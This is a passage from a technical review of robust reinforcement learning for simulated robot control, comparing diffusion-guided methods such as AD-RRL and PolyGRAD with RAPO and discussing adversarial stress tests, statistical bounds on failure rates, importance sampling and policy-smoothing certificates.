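| TRPO | 3,270 ± 273 | 2,015 ± 540 | 3,091 ± 268 | −6.22 ± 0.85 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. On InvertedPendulum, AD-RRL, PolyGRAD, DR-PPO and PPO all reached the maximum of 1,000.

AD-RRL had the highest average on HalfCheetah, the walker and Reacher, and PolyGRAD was slightly ahead on the hopper. The largest gap between the two, 868 points, was on the walker, but five runs per method are too few to establish a real difference. If the standard errors describe the spread over those five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −380 to 2,120. The gap on Reacher looks small, but the statistical evidence for it is stronger.

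Much of AD-RRL's lead over PPO comes from the diffusion model. PolyGRAD, which uses a diffusion model without adversarial guidance, achieved 65% of that lead on the walker and 86% on HalfCheetah.

AD-RRL's results also varied less between runs than PolyGRAD's. Its standard errors on the hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker were 2.4 to 3.8 times smaller. Training on bad segments may prevent some runs from ending with a poor policy, although five runs give only a rough estimate of spread.

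### Returns under changed physics

Foffano and colleagues then changed one physical parameter at a time. They varied the hopper's mass from roughly 0.6 to 1.3 times normal, but gravity only from about 0.85 to 1.1 times normal. HalfCheetah's mass and friction went up to twice their normal values. They also varied the walker's mass and friction, the strength of Reacher's motors, and the masses and gravity in the pendulum task.

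AD-RRL earned the highest or near-highest average return over most of these ranges. It clearly beat PolyGRAD when Foffano and colleagues changed the mass of the walker or HalfCheetah. The methods differed less on Reacher. PPO and TRPO performed surprisingly well, which the researchers attribute to the well-tuned software library they used.

The hopper results are the most convincing evidence that guidance improved robustness. PolyGRAD's hopper did slightly better under normal physics, but AD-RRL's did better once the mass or gravity changed, so better performance under normal physics can't explain AD-RRL's advantage. On the walker, AD-RRL was already 25% ahead under normal physics, and a higher return under changed physics can then mean only that the policy walks better. For example, a policy that falls from 4,000 to 3,000 still has a higher return than one that falls from 3,000 to 2,700,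 even though it lost a quarter of its return and the other lost a tenth.

AD-RRL's performance also fell under extreme changes, including to the hopper's mass, though it still outperformed the other methods. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the generator rarely produces what happens under very different physics, because its segments are hard but plausible under normal physics.

CVaR's theoretical guarantee covers only changes that make existing trajectories more or less likely. From the same state and action, a heavier hopper usually ends up in a state the normal hopper could not have reached, so the guarantee does not apply, even if the added weight is small. The policy's better returns on the heavier hopper must therefore come from behavior that happens to carry over, such as keeping the torso well away from the angle at which a run ends.

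### What the comparison isolates

PolyGRAD is the closest control for AD-RRL, which is built on it and mainly adds guidance towards low-return segments. But comparing the two can't show whether the low returns are the reason the guidance helps. The guidance also pushes generated states away from the model's usual predictions, so the policy trains on more varied and slightly wrong physics. Domain randomisation helps policies in a similar way without aiming at bad outcomes.

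Training policies with a sampler that pushes equally hard in a random direction would test whether the adversarial direction matters or variety is enough. If those policies did as well as AD-RRL's, variety would be enough. Direction may matter less than expected for ordinary performance. When Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues later steered a diffusion model toward *high* return on HalfCheetah, their policies scored 4,188, about the same as AD-RRL's 4,126. However, the two experiments may differ in other settings, and the comparison covers only normal physics.

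Several of the other methods are poor baselines because their policies had not learned the task. M2TD3's hopper scored 362 under normal physics, while a hopper that stands still scores about 1,000, so beating M2TD3 under changed gravity shows almost nothing about robustness. DR-PPO's score on Reacher was similarly bad. Both methods have to learn to act under a range of physics, and 1.5 million steps may have been too few.

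Foffano and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the methods without a world model 3 million training steps, twice as many as AD-RRL got. AD-RRL still performed better or about as well on average. But with the extra training, M2TD3, which trains directly against the worst physics, did best on the walker.

Whether extra practice is an unfair advantage depends on how hard it is to get. PolyGRAD took two days and 14 hours to train a policy on the cluster, and the guidance in AD-RRL added roughly half again, for a total of nearly four days. PPO needed only half an hour on a laptop. The 1.5 million hopper steps equal three hours and 20 minutes of hopping. In a simulator, almost anyone would rather generate more steps than spend days on a diffusion model, but on a real robot each fall might mean a repair, so needing fewer steps could justify the longer training.

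A further gap concerns the generated segments themselves. Foffano and colleagues set out to sample from the worst share α of trajectories, but the December 2025 version of their paper reports no value for α and no test of whether the segments fall in that share. Its results measure the finished policies. Such a test would be fairly easy to run:

1. Generate a large unguided batch and a guided batch from the same starting states.
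2. Calculate every segment's return with the real reward rule instead of the return network.
3. Find the return that marks off the worst tenth of the unguided batch, if α is 0.1.
4. Count how many guided segments fall below it.

A perfect CVaR sampler would put all its samples below the threshold. In the idealised one-dimensional case, where guidance shifts the samples by 2.05 standard deviations, about 78% would fall below it. A much lower share would suggest that the return network was guiding the samples poorly and that the policies had improved for some other reason.

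The paper also reports average returns, although the training objective is CVaR, the average return over the worst runs. Reporting CVaR for the finished policies would test that objective directly, and it could be calculated from the individual returns without new experiments.

### Making the physics worse instead of the trajectory

If a simulator's physics can be varied freely, a method can train a policy under hard conditions without a learned world model. *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a diffusion model to generate training environments instead of trajectories. The paper guides generation with the agent's regret, which is how far the agent falls short of what it could have achieved.

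Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use no diffusion model at all. Their method, RAPO, keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. It trains a policy with PPO as follows:

1. It runs the policy under normal physics.
2. For each state and action in the run, it draws several of the simulators and computes the next state in each.
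3. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each next state, meaning the return the policy can expect from there.
4. The program combines these values into one pessimistic estimate and uses it to update the policy.
5. It makes simulators in which the policy does badly more likely to be drawn next time.

The pessimistic estimate of the value of the next state is

$$V_{\text{rob}} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\lambda V(s'_j)}\right) - \frac{b}{\lambda}$$

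where $V(s'_j)$ is the value of the next state in the $j$-th of $m$ simulators, $b$ is a KL budget and λ is chosen to make the result as high as possible. This is the formula for entropic value at risk, applied to a single step.

Suppose three simulators lead to states worth 100 and a fourth, with a slippery floor, leads to one worth 60. The plain average is 90. A budget of 0.144 nats lets the adversary raise the fourth simulator's weight from a quarter to a half, which lowers the estimate to 80. Putting all the weight on the fourth simulator would lower it to 60 but would require a budget of log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

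Step 5 uses the same exponential weighting. If the simulators start out equally likely, simulator $k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $h_k$ is the average value of the states it leads to. A second KL budget sets β and keeps the worst simulator from getting nearly all the weight.

RAPO therefore trains the policy on ordinary situations, scored by how badly they could turn out, and never on adversarial trajectories. It also applies the budget $b$ separately to each step, whereas AD-RRL has one budget for a whole segment. With a discount factor of 0.99, RAPO's total discounted budget over a long run can reach 100 times $b$.

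### How well RAPO's policies held up

Kim and Sreenath tested policies for the walker, hopper, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot, with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque each scaled from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2. RAPO's walker performed about as well as PPO's within that range. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, domain randomisation delayed the decline, and RAPO's returns fell much less. Friction above the normal level made no difference to any method, so those tests reveal little about robustness.

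They also tested a simulated quadrotor drone that carries a load on a flexible cable and has to move the load along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load on a one-metre cable, with random forces up to twice as strong.

| Method | Crashes, harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, training conditions (cm) |
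|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

EPOpt trains the policy on the worst-performing share of runs from varied simulators, and RARL trains it against an adversary that applies forces. The tracking errors exclude runs that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they are.

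Plain domain randomisation prevented most of PPO's crashes, and RAPO prevented the rest, but the size of RAPO's additional improvement is uncertain. Kim and Sreenath say they counted crashes over 20 episodes, but they report crash rates of 12% and 16%, which aren't possible with 20 episodes. All the reported rates are possible with 100 episodes, for example 20 for each of five trained policies. If RAPO had no crashes in 100 episodes, its true crash rate is probably below 3%. If it had none in only 20, the rate could be as high as 14%, and RAPO might be no safer than domain randomisation.

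Kim and Sreenath removed parts of RAPO to see what each contributed. Policies trained with neither the pessimistic estimates nor the reweighting of simulators were the least robust. RAPO also uses a small network to predict λ, and replacing that network with a direct numerical search made the policies less robust. But the published algorithm already corrects the network's prediction by numerical search, so it isn't clear why the network should matter much.

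In separate experiments on the four walking and running robots, every RAPO training run finished within 45 minutes, about 120 times faster than AD-RRL, although the hardware and simulators differ. Increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 16 also helped, but going to 32 brought little or no further gain.

Nobody has compared RAPO and AD-RRL on the same tests, so we can't tell from their results which makes policies more robust. The results do suggest that an engineer with an adjustable simulator and a list of parameters that might change can use RAPO, or domain randomisation, with a fraction of the compute AD-RRL needs. AD-RRL seems to make more sense when only one environment is available and each run in it is expensive.

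### Why a new adversarial search is a harder test

Both studies tested their policies in conditions chosen in advance. A policy can do well in such tests and still fail easily in conditions the tests don't include. The tests do take little compute, and they are repeatable and put every policy under the same conditions. For AD-RRL they are also a fair test of generalisation, because its policies never trained on the altered physics.

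One reason is that rare failures barely change the average return. If a heavier hopper falls in one run out of 50 and scores 1,500 instead of its usual 3,500, its average drops by only about 1%.

The tests also change only one parameter at a time, which leaves most combinations untested. With three parameters and eight settings for each, this gives 24 tests, while testing every combination would take 512. A hopper might cope with extra weight or a slippery floor alone, but not with both. The altered physics stays constant throughout each run, so the floor never becomes slippery just when the policy is least able to recover.

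An adversarial search can look for these combinations and moments, and it adapts to the policy it is testing. The search has to be new, because a policy trained with AD-RRL has had 1.5 million steps to learn how to handle the generator used in its training. Failures that generator can't produce, such as a fall that develops over a full second, never appeared in that training.

In research on observation attacks, Sun and colleagues found that existing defences looked effective largely because the usual attacks were too weak. The badly tuned attackers that Andam and colleagues describe could likewise make a policy look more robust than it is.

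To compare AD-RRL and PolyGRAD more fairly, a tester would freeze policies trained with each, pair those with similar returns under normal physics, and search for falls in MuJoCo with a method such as DiFS. The disturbances could include shoves, changes in friction and extra weight, each with a stated probability. The tester should run a new search for each policy. If they searched for failures only in PolyGRAD's hopper and replayed them on AD-RRL's, AD-RRL would look safer than it is, because the failures would be tailored to PolyGRAD's policy.

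The tester could then compare how likely each policy is to fall, or how unlikely a disturbance has to be to make it fall. At the speed of the laptop PPO runs, a search of 100,000 full hopper runs would take only about 33 hours, roughly a third of the time needed to train one AD-RRL policy.

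## What does a failed or a passed test show about a policy's robustness?

If a failure recurs on replay, the policy can fail under the stated conditions, even if it passes every later test. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this search found none within its budget, and another may find one within minutes.

A replayed failure is also limited evidence. If the hopper falls in MuJoCo when shoved just before landing, the tester knows that this version of the policy can fall in this simulator under a shove of that size. The fall doesn't show how often such shoves occur, whether a real robot would fall, or whether another policy would do better.

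A search that finds no failures can be misleading. Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid policies trained by reinforcement learning, and one of their searches started each trained policy from the postures that had led to falls during training. This search found no falls for one policy, although random testing did. That policy had probably learned to handle those postures but still had other weaknesses.

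A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of robustness if the tester knows how reliably the search finds failures that exist. The tester can measure this by running the search on other policies with known failures, such as earlier versions from several training runs. If it finds a failure in each of 20 such policies, its chance of finding one in another policy of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. That figure is probably too high for the finished policy, because its failures are likely to be rarer.

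### How many clean runs rule out a failure rate?

Random testing under nominal conditions does put a number on a clean result. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A thousand such runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%.

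| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | System with about this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,000 | – |
| 1 in 110,000 | 330,000 | Typical humanoid policy |
| 3.6 in a million | 830,000 | Toy problem with two disturbances |
| 5.6 in ten million | 5.4 million | Hand-written lunar lander controller |

Running this many tests is sometimes feasible in simulation. At the random-sampling speed reported for the lander, 5.4 million runs would take about a day and a half on one processor core. Real-world testing is harder to do at this scale. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that its car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without causing any.

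If some runs fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.30% with no failures and 0.47% with one.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used this bound to accept or reject policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. They trained 12 policies with four reinforcement learning algorithms on three simulated robot tasks and ran each policy 10,000 times. To pass, a policy needed an upper bound of at most 5% on its failure rate. Only two passed under normal conditions. They rejected one policy for a simulated car that failed in 4.60% of its runs, because its upper bound was 5.10%.

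The result also depends on what counts as a failure. GS and colleagues counted a run as failed if the policy didn't complete the task or exceeded a limit on safety costs. Another of their car policies completed the task in all 10,000 runs but exceeded the safety limit in 19.5% of them. A tester who looked only at task completion would have reported a failure rate below 0.05%.

A bound on a policy's failure rate applies only to the conditions in which the policy was tested. One of the two policies that passed had a failure rate of 2.9% under normal conditions. This rose only to 3.0% with noise in its actions, but to 68% when the same level of noise also affected its observations.

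When a tester tries many conditions or many policies, some will pass by luck. Suppose 50 policies each have a true failure rate of 0.3%, and the tester runs each one 1,000 times. Two or three will probably have a clean record. If the tester picks one of those and quotes the $3/n$ bound, the stated confidence of 95% is wrong. Computing the bound from fresh runs of the chosen policy solves this. The tester can also compute every bound at a higher confidence level, as GS and colleagues did when they tested each policy at nine combinations of noise. They divided the allowed 10% chance of error by nine, which raises the bound after 10,000 clean runs from 0.023% to 0.045%.

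Uesato and colleagues had to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid policy, saved at regular intervals during training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those. They then used an adversarial search that corrected for its own bias to pick a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version was not a safe choice either.

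Bounds on average reward can be much weaker than bounds on failure rates. In one test, a policy averaged a reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs, but GS and colleagues could guarantee only that its true average was at least −278. Their formula has to allow for rewards anywhere in the possible range, and the gap of about 300 between the measured average and the bound implies a range of about 20,000.

### Correcting the count of adversarial failures

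The search favours failures, so the share of adversarial samples that fail is not a failure rate. It also can't be used to rank systems by safety. In the tests at a four-way intersection, the diffusion model produced collisions far more often when the second car came from the south than when it came from the north, even though collisions with a car from the north were about 500 times more common under random sampling.

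Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failing disturbance sequence $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$, its nominal density divided by its density under the search. The weights come from multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$:

$$P(\text{fail}) = \int \mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]\, p(x)\, dx = \int \mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over samples from the search, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ such samples:

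$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_j \text{ fails}]$$

This requires that the tester can calculate the ratio of the densities and that $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure can naturally occur.

To estimate the probability of failure, Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions from the natural distribution and kept each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is a network's prediction of the chance of failure. They then weighted each kept condition in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ to correct for this selection. They show that the square root gives the most precise estimate when the rest of the run depends on chance. A starting condition with a predicted 1% chance of failure is ten times as likely to be kept as one with a predicted 0.01% chance, although its predicted chance of failure is a hundred times higher.

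They then measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time. The humanoid needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing. A driving policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, needed 750, compared with 11,000. For the humanoid, estimating the rate still took hundreds of times more runs than finding a single fall.

With a diffusion model that generates disturbances, the tester knows $p(x)$ but usually not $q(x)$, because many denoising paths can lead to the same sequence. One way around this is to weight the whole path. If $x_0$ is the finished sequence and $x_N$ the initial noise, the weight is

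$$w = \frac{p(x_0)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i \mid x_{i-1})}{q(x_N)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} q(x_{i-1} \mid x_i)}$$

where $r$ is the fixed step that adds noise during training. Every factor is known, and the weighted count still averages out to the true failure rate. (The last denoising step has to add a little noise, or its density doesn't exist.) The drawback is that these weights vary more than the exact ratio would. Over hundreds of denoising steps they may vary so much that the estimate is useless.

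When a model generates states, the tester doesn't know the true density of a trajectory. Weighting the trajectories can therefore recover only the policy's failure rate under the unguided model, which reflects any errors that model makes about physics.

### When the search misses a failure region

The toy problem has two failure regions, each with a probability of 1.8 in a million, so the true failure rate is 3.6 in a million. Suppose a search reaches only one region, with half of its samples distributed like natural failures there and the other half safe.

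Each failure then has a weight of 1.8 in a million divided by one half, or 3.6 in a million. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 500 failures and estimates a failure rate of 1.8 in a million, half the true rate. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 1.7 to 1.9 in a million, and the true rate is more than 30 standard errors from the estimate. More runs would narrow the interval further but would not correct the estimate.

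The estimate is wrong because this search breaks the formula's condition that $q(x)$ be above zero for every possible failure. But a search that meets the condition can do almost as badly. Suppose one sample in 10,000, on average, lands in the other region. In 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that none does, and the estimate is again about half the true rate. If one does, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 20 in a million, more than five times the true rate. The estimates average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but a tester who makes only one will usually report a rate that is too low.

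Uesato and colleagues give the same warning about searches with poor coverage. Their network partly guards against this problem by predicting higher failure probabilities for conditions unlike its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the computation, and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. Random tests help little when failures are as rare as in the toy problem. Even five million random runs there would produce only about 18 failures, while the wrong estimate predicts nine.

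They checked their own estimates against 20 million random runs of the humanoid and five million of the driving policy. Few studies have such a solid reference. However, an estimate of half the true rate still falls within a factor of three, so their main result can't rule out a missed region as large as the one in this example. (They report that the method also beat random testing under other error limits.)

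### What policy smoothing guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has tried. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for observation attacks. Their method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to everything the policy observes. The attacker can change the observations by $\epsilon_t$ at each step, within a budget $B$ for the whole run:

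$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

If the noisy policy succeeds with probability at least $p$ without an attack, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The guarantee works because the noise partly hides the attack. If $B$ is small compared with σ, ordinary noise could easily have produced most of the inputs that the policy receives under attack, so its behaviour can't change much overall. In the language of KL divergence, the attack can shift the distribution of runs by at most $B^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. At $B = 2.15\sigma$, that equals the 2.30 nats of the low-return sampler at α = 0.1.

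The guarantee weakens quickly as the attack grows:

| Evidence without an attack | Highest failure rate, no attack | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ | $B = 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10,000 noisy runs | 0.03% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 33% |
| Failure rate of at most 5% | 5% | 26% | 64% | 91% |

A budget of σ is also small when an attacker must spread it over a long run. In a 1,000-step hopper run, it allows an error of about 3% of σ per step, shared among all eleven readings.

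Kumar and colleagues tested reinforcement learning policies on two control tasks and two Atari games, using 10,000 runs for each certificate. On the pole-balancing task Cartpole and a one-goal version of Pong, the noisy policy's guaranteed score exceeded an undefended policy's score under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong, which ends at 21 goals, the guarantee was useless. A brief attack in Pong affects only a goal or two, but the theorem must also hold in environments where one false observation ruins everything that follows.

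Attacks on the noisy policies did much less damage than the guarantee allows. Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether the guarantee is too pessimistic for these tasks or the attacks were too weak. But they prove that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the environment, by constructing a one-step game in which an attacker does exactly as much damage as the guarantee allows.

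The certificate covers only false observations. A hopper with an excellent certificate may still fall when its foot slips, because the theorem assumes the same physics with and without the attack. A stress test that generates shoves and slippery floors therefore covers risks the certificate does not.

GS and colleagues also call their results certificates, including those from tests with adversarial noise. Those certificates give an upper bound on the failure rate only under the attack they ran, so a stronger attack with the same noise limit could cause more failures.

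### Newer certificates

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) have since tried to get stronger guarantees from the same approach. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, they train the policy to score its best action well above the runner-up, so that a small change in the input is less likely to alter the choice. This doubled the guaranteed return on a version of Cartpole, the best case, and improved it less on Atari games. Training took about twice as long on most tasks. The method works only for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, so it wouldn't apply directly to the hopper's continuous torques. Wang and colleagues note that guaranteed returns under policy smoothing fall rapidly to zero as the permitted attack grows.

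Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad runs extra weight:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

This is the exponential average used in entropic value at risk, so their guarantee is more informative about the worst runs than a guarantee on the mean. On Cartpole, a learned lunar lander policy and a machine-replacement problem, training that penalised risk generally raised the guaranteed values, especially for larger attacks, but too much caution lowered them again. Kumar and colleagues proved that an attacker who changes only the first observation is the worst case for the probability of an event. Li and colleagues assume such an attacker in their derivation without proving that it is the worst case.

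Both methods certify the policy with added noise, which can hurt its performance. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adding noise to policies that steer several agents around each other cut their success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The researchers therefore deploy the policy without noise and use the certificate only to check how smoothly the policy responds to its inputs. This is sensible, but it leaves the deployed policy without a guarantee.

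### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a passed or failed test only if they know what the tester did. A report should state:

- The exact version of the policy, including whether its exploratory or smoothing noise was on. A result for one saved version doesn't carry over to the next.
- The simulator and its settings, the starting conditions, and the definition of failure.
- The disturbance budget, meaning which disturbances the search could use, how large they could be, and their stated probabilities. If the search steered a diffusion model, the steering strength belongs here too.
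- The search effort, including the number of runs, the computing time, and the settings the tester tried and abandoned. If the search found nothing, the report should say how often the same search finds failures in policies known to have them.
- The share of generated failures that replays confirmed, with the number replayed.
- The coverage check, meaning how many known failures the generator could reproduce and which kinds it missed. Any estimated failure rate needs this beside its confidence interval, because the interval doesn't include the risk of a missed region.
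- The results of a second search that works differently, such as random testing or a trained adversary. If one search finds eight kinds of failure, the other finds six, and four are the same, they have found ten kinds between them. If the two searches were independent, the expected total would be 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, which suggests that about two kinds are still missing. The real number is probably higher, since both searches tend to find the easy failures.
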